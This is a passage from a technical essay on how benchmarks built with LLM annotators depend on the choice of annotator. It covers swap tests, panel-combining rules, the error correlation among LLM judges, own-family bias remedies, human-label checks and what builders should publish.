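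The published BenchBuilder results limit how much a shared bias of this kind could have distorted the rankings. Human votes separated 43 of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, and each benchmark put at least 37 of those 43 in the same order as the votes. A shared bias evidently did not greatly change the ranking of those models on the kinds of question Chatbot Arena's visitors ask. It could still matter for models closer in ability, or for subjects those visitors rarely raise.

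### What stays fixed in a swap

Changing the annotator can reveal only the annotator's effects. Both benchmarks share the rest of the pipeline and any biases it introduces.

The rubric may be the most important of these fixed parts because, according to the BenchBuilder paper, its seven criteria may favour technical prompts. The cut-off score of 6 makes this worse, since a prompt can fail only one criterion. A request for a short story will usually fail on technical accuracy, so it must meet all the others, including domain knowledge and problem-solving. A routine programming task can fail on creativity and still pass, because it easily meets the technical criteria. Two annotators that applied these rules perfectly would agree completely and both select few stories, so a swap test would not reveal the problem.

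The prompt pool also stays the same. An annotator can choose only from prompts that Chatbot Arena visitors typed, so if few visitors asked about nursing or accounting, neither benchmark will test those subjects much. Only the separate WildChat experiment changed the pool.

The embeddings determine the topics before the annotator scores anything. The topic that combined a card puzzle with a folk tune would exist under any annotator, and its mean score would help determine whether either prompt was kept. The embedding model also came from OpenAI, so if it stayed the same when Llama-3-70B replaced the original annotator, the resulting benchmark still depended on an OpenAI model.

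Both benchmarks are compared with the same human ranking, which comes from Chatbot Arena votes. If those voters favor long or confident answers over correct ones, a benchmark that reproduces this preference will match the ranking better. The prompts also come from the same website as the votes. Two annotators can therefore both seem to select prompts that measure quality in general, when those prompts predict the opinions of one group of users.

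Voorhees's information retrieval study has the same limitation. She changed the assessors, but they all used the same queries and documents. Her result is strong evidence that rankings can stay stable when assessors disagree, but it doesn't show that the queries represent what people search for.

### When similar gains are enough

Similar gains are evidence against the claim that only a particular proprietary model can run the pipeline. Llama-3-70B comes from a different company than GPT-4-Turbo, and anyone can download its weights, yet the prompts it selected achieved most of GPT-4-Turbo's gain over random prompts. The relevance labels that Rahmani and colleagues collected are further evidence, since Llama-3-70B's labels ranked search systems at least as well as GPT-4o's under the same method.

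This is useful whichever of the four explanations is right. With an open annotator, a builder can label private prompts without sending them to another company, keep using the same annotator after a provider withdraws its older models, and pay far less for labelling. If the gain turns out to come mainly from selecting long prompts, the builder has lost little and could switch to an even cheaper method.

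A shared bias is also tolerable when the aim is only to predict Chatbot Arena's ranking cheaply. A developer who wants an early estimate of a new model's ranking needs a benchmark that tracks the Arena votes, and both annotators produced one. It matters little for that purpose whether the prompts are good in other ways.

Other uses require more than similar gains across annotators. A law firm choosing between two leading models needs to know how well they draft contracts, and two benchmarks that both leave out most legal writing could both rank the wrong model higher. The firm would learn more from 50 prompts its own lawyers chose than from a third annotator applying the same seven questions to the same pool.

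## Reducing dependence on one annotator

A swap test produces several annotators' labels for the same pool of prompts. Combining those labels can make a benchmark depend less on any one model, but some ways of combining them increase that dependence.

### Four ways to combine annotators

With BenchBuilder's cut-off of 6, a builder could keep a prompt if:

- the average of the annotators' quality scores is at least 6
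- most annotators give it at least 6
- any annotator gives it at least 6
- all annotators give it at least 6

Take the C++ puzzle about three cards, and suppose three annotators label it like this:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving, technical accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Complexity | yes | yes | no |
| Creativity | yes | no | no |
| Real-world application | no | yes | no |
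| **Quality score** | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The average is 5.3, so averaging rejects the puzzle. A majority vote keeps it because A and B both pass it. The "any" rule also keeps it, but the "all" rule rejects it because C fails it.

The result can change if the builder combines the labels on each criterion before counting them. A majority vote then accepts complexity but not creativity or real-world application, so the puzzle scores 5 and fails, although two of the three annotators passed it. A prompt that all three annotators reject can also pass. If each annotator says no to two criteria that the other two accept, all three score the prompt 5, but a majority vote on each criterion gives it a 7.

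Averaging scores with a cut-off of 6 is nearly the same as requiring every annotator to give at least a 6, because almost no prompts score 7. With three annotators, a cut-off of 5.6 would allow one to give a 5 if the other two gave a 6. One advantage of averaging over voting is that it distinguishes a prompt with scores of 6, 6 and 5 from one with scores of 6, 6 and 1.

The number of prompts each rule keeps depends on how much the annotators agree. Suppose there are 75,000 prompts and each of three annotators passes 18% of them, or 13,500. The middle column uses a beta-binomial model, a standard description of correlated yes-or-no decisions:

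| Rule | Identical decisions | Decisions correlated at 0.6 | Independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 13,500 | 20,500 | 33,600 |
| Majority | 13,500 | 12,800 | 6,400 |
| All | 13,500 | 7,200 | 400 |

The "any" rule also lets in prompts on the subjects each annotator tends to pick, along with those it picks by mistake, while the "all" rule keeps mostly prompts that clearly meet the criteria. In the earlier example of two annotators and 1,000 prompts, the "any" rule would keep 600 prompts, of which 82.5% are good, and miss 240 good ones. The "all" rule would keep 450, of which 90% are good, and miss 330 good ones.

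The "any" and "all" rules can both increase dependence on a single model. One lenient annotator can fill the benchmark with prompts that only it accepted under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule lets one strict annotator exclude almost every prompt. Equalising the pass rates with percentile cut-offs reduces this problem. Majority voting and averaging are safer for a builder mainly worried about dependence. The "all" rule makes more sense where a wrong acceptance has serious consequences, and *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses it for committees of models that check database queries.

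Builders can also mix the rules. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) filtered web text for training language models, keeping documents that scored well with at least one of two quality classifiers and passed at least one of two simpler checks, on readability and tokens per character. Its cut-offs kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, whereas recent filters with a single quality model removed about 90% of their data. Small models trained on the result averaged 58.4 on a set of tests, compared with 56.3 for FineWeb. But DCLM's dataset, which uses one classifier and has 3.8 trillion tokens, reached 61.4. The pipelines differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of combining annotators, but the combination seems to have helped more with quantity than with quality.

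### How many annotators is a panel worth?

Replacing one model with several became popular for judges first. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, the panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with human votes, against 0.667 for GPT-4 alone, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4-Turbo. These correlations fit a ranking of nine models, so the panel agreed with the human ranking on only two more of the 36 pairs of models than GPT-4 did.

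A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If *k* annotators have equally large errors, and the errors of any two correlate at *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one annotator. The panel is therefore worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent annotators. Three annotators with *r* = 0.6 are worth 3/2.2, or about 1.4. Adding more helps very little, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

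The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the annotators' errors, so estimating it requires some trusted labels. In the example with 1,000 prompts, each annotator disagrees with the experts on 360 prompts, and both are wrong on 285. That gives an error correlation of 0.67, so the pair is equivalent to 1.2 independent annotators.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families make independent errors. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel.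 Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing one model per family did not help. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Panels of people did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though this estimate comes from simulated panels of ten.

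Larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes on similar tasks. Choosing members more carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, which raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A builder would need human labels to find such replacements.

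Running one annotator several times is a poor substitute for a panel because the repeated runs provide almost no independent check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model on one dataset. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Repeated runs can still break ties between quality scores.

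All these measurements concern judges or similar classifiers, and nobody has published the error correlation between BenchBuilder's annotators. If their errors are similarly correlated, a panel would correct few of them. A panel could still reduce annotator dependence, because replacing an annotator changes only the errors particular to it, and averaging three annotators cuts the variance of those errors to a third. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a modest benefit of this kind in text labelling. A majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a majority vote across the human coders raised it by 0.08.

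### Remedies for benchmarks that models write

Researchers have tested remedies for own-family advantage mainly on benchmarks with model-written questions. Yuan and colleagues' Silencer method has several models each write a benchmark. The models pool their topic lists, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their own answers after seeing the others' answers. The method then merges the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results correlate better with the merged benchmark's results.

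Averaged over all the settings they tested, Silencer cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens. Most of the improvement came from merging:

| Self-bias after each step | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics, rewording and answer checks | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
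| Merging with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Merging with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Dilution explains much of this, because with three writers each model wrote only a third of the questions. Dilution alone would reduce the 0.100 self-bias left in mathematics to 0.033. The measured self-bias was 0.031 with three writers and equal weights, and it fell to 0.008 with seven writers.

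A prompt-curation pipeline could copy the merging step by letting each of three annotators select a third of the benchmark's prompts. Equal shares would be safer than Silencer's weighting, which favours benchmarks that agree with the majority. If most annotators shared a bias, that weighting would penalise the one that didn't. BenchBuilder has no equivalent of the answer checks.

Xu and colleagues tried making the source texts more varied. From the 200 texts each model wrote in Aymara and in Bemba, they picked the 50 least similar to the model's other texts, the 50 most similar, and 50 at random. The table shows how many places better a model ranked on its own texts than on the other models' texts:

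| Texts and judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, independent metric | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.205 |
| Random, independent metric | 0.207 | 0.240 | 0.053 |
| Most varied, independent metric | 0.170 | 0.195 | −0.045 |
| Most similar, writer as judge | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.685 |
| Random, writer as judge | 0.342 | 0.256 | 0.616 |
| Most varied, writer as judge | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.600 |

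Random selection is the fairer baseline, since no builder would deliberately choose the most repetitive texts. With the independent metric, choosing varied texts removed about 18% of Gemini's advantage, 19% of GPT-4.1's and all of Claude's. Xu and colleagues call the reduction for Claude "more modest", but it is the largest in their table. When the same model wrote and judged, variety still reduced Gemini's advantage but made almost no difference to the other two. Variety can't correct a judge's preference for its own family. It would probably add little to BenchBuilder, whose prompts come from people.

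### Leaving the annotator out of the ranking

A model that wrote a benchmark's questions or reference answers should not be ranked on it, since the model may repeat its own work, as the drafting models in CroissantMiner probably did. The case for excluding a model that only selected prompts is weaker, but the benchmark loses little by excluding it if the builder can select prompts with an older model that nobody needs to rank.

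Excluding the annotator's whole family removes many more models. Without OpenAI's models, Arena-Hard-Auto would have lost five of its 20 tested models, including the leader. Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how the own-family advantage compares with the gaps in the ranking. Suppose a swap test estimates the advantage at 1 point and rules out anything above 2. A related model that leads its nearest rival by 6 points can stay, because the advantage is too small to explain its lead. If it leads by 1 point, the builder should call the result a tie or leave the model out.

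If no one has run a swap test, excluding the annotator's model family is the cautious choice when a model wrote the answers. When the annotator only selected human-written prompts, it seems enough to mark models from that family in the ranking and warn readers about close results.

Exclusion also leaves the prompts unchanged. If the annotator favours programming prompts, the benchmark still favours those remaining models that are good at programming. A panel of annotators from different model families addresses this more directly, provided no tested family dominates it. Awuni and colleagues recommend the same for judges. They found that a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two competing models gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

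### Checking against human labels

Human labels can reveal mistakes that every model in a panel makes. The best evidence of their value comes from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of filtering such pairs. Filtering by a group of language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over filtering without those examples.

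The human annotators could also use search engines and language models, though they had to make the final decision themselves. In a separate comparison, a reward model that started at 71.0 reached 71.4 when trained on labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when they also had model-written notes on what to look for, and 74.2 with the full procedure. The three sets of data differed by up to 0.6 points, more than the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels. These experiments cover only the first of eight rounds of curation, and training a reward model is a different task from choosing benchmark prompts. But they suggest that people need time and tools to label well, so someone who labels the card puzzle for complexity should probably try to solve it first.

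A benchmark builder needs people to label only a sample of the pool. A random sample of 200 rejected prompts would estimate the share of good ones to within about 7 percentage points. To find out whether the annotators reject too much legal or creative writing, the builder would need a separate sample for each subject, and 50 prompts would give a margin of about 14 points. The builder can also use the labels to calculate the error correlations for choosing a panel, and as examples in the annotators' instructions. Some labels should be set aside for the final check, because a panel will look better than it is on the labels used to choose it.

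### What to publish

Other researchers can check a benchmark's dependence on its annotator only if they have the right records:

| What to publish | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The annotator's exact version, settings and dates of use | Repeating the labelling, or knowing that the model is no longer available |
| The full rubric and instruction, and the code that reads the replies | Separating a change of annotator from a change of wording or format |
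| All labels and quality scores, including those of rejected prompts | Calculating kappa, trying other cut-offs and looking for good prompts that the annotator missed |
| Pass rates for each criterion, prompt filter and topic filter | Telling strictness apart from disagreement about which prompts are better |
| Each tested model's score and interval with each annotator | Estimating own-family advantage and comparing the top of the rankings |

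Builders should also report how many replies the code failed to read and what it did with them. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by as much as 0.317 when two judges debated an answer, but they had to treat this result as only suggestive because the code had replaced unreadable first-round replies with a vote for answer A without recording how often. They also recommend that anyone using a panel publish the correlation between its members' errors as well as the number of members.

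Some prompts contain personal information, so a pipeline's builders may be unable to release the whole pool. Li, Yu and Li published their judges' votes for a set of online comments without redistributing the comments. Builders could likewise release an identifier, a topic number and every annotator's labels for each prompt, and withhold the text where necessary.

The swap results should include the number of eligible prompts the annotators share, the results of rerunning the same annotator, and the scores from the random baseline. Builders should publish these results even if the ranking changes, so that users know which comparisons depend on the annotator.
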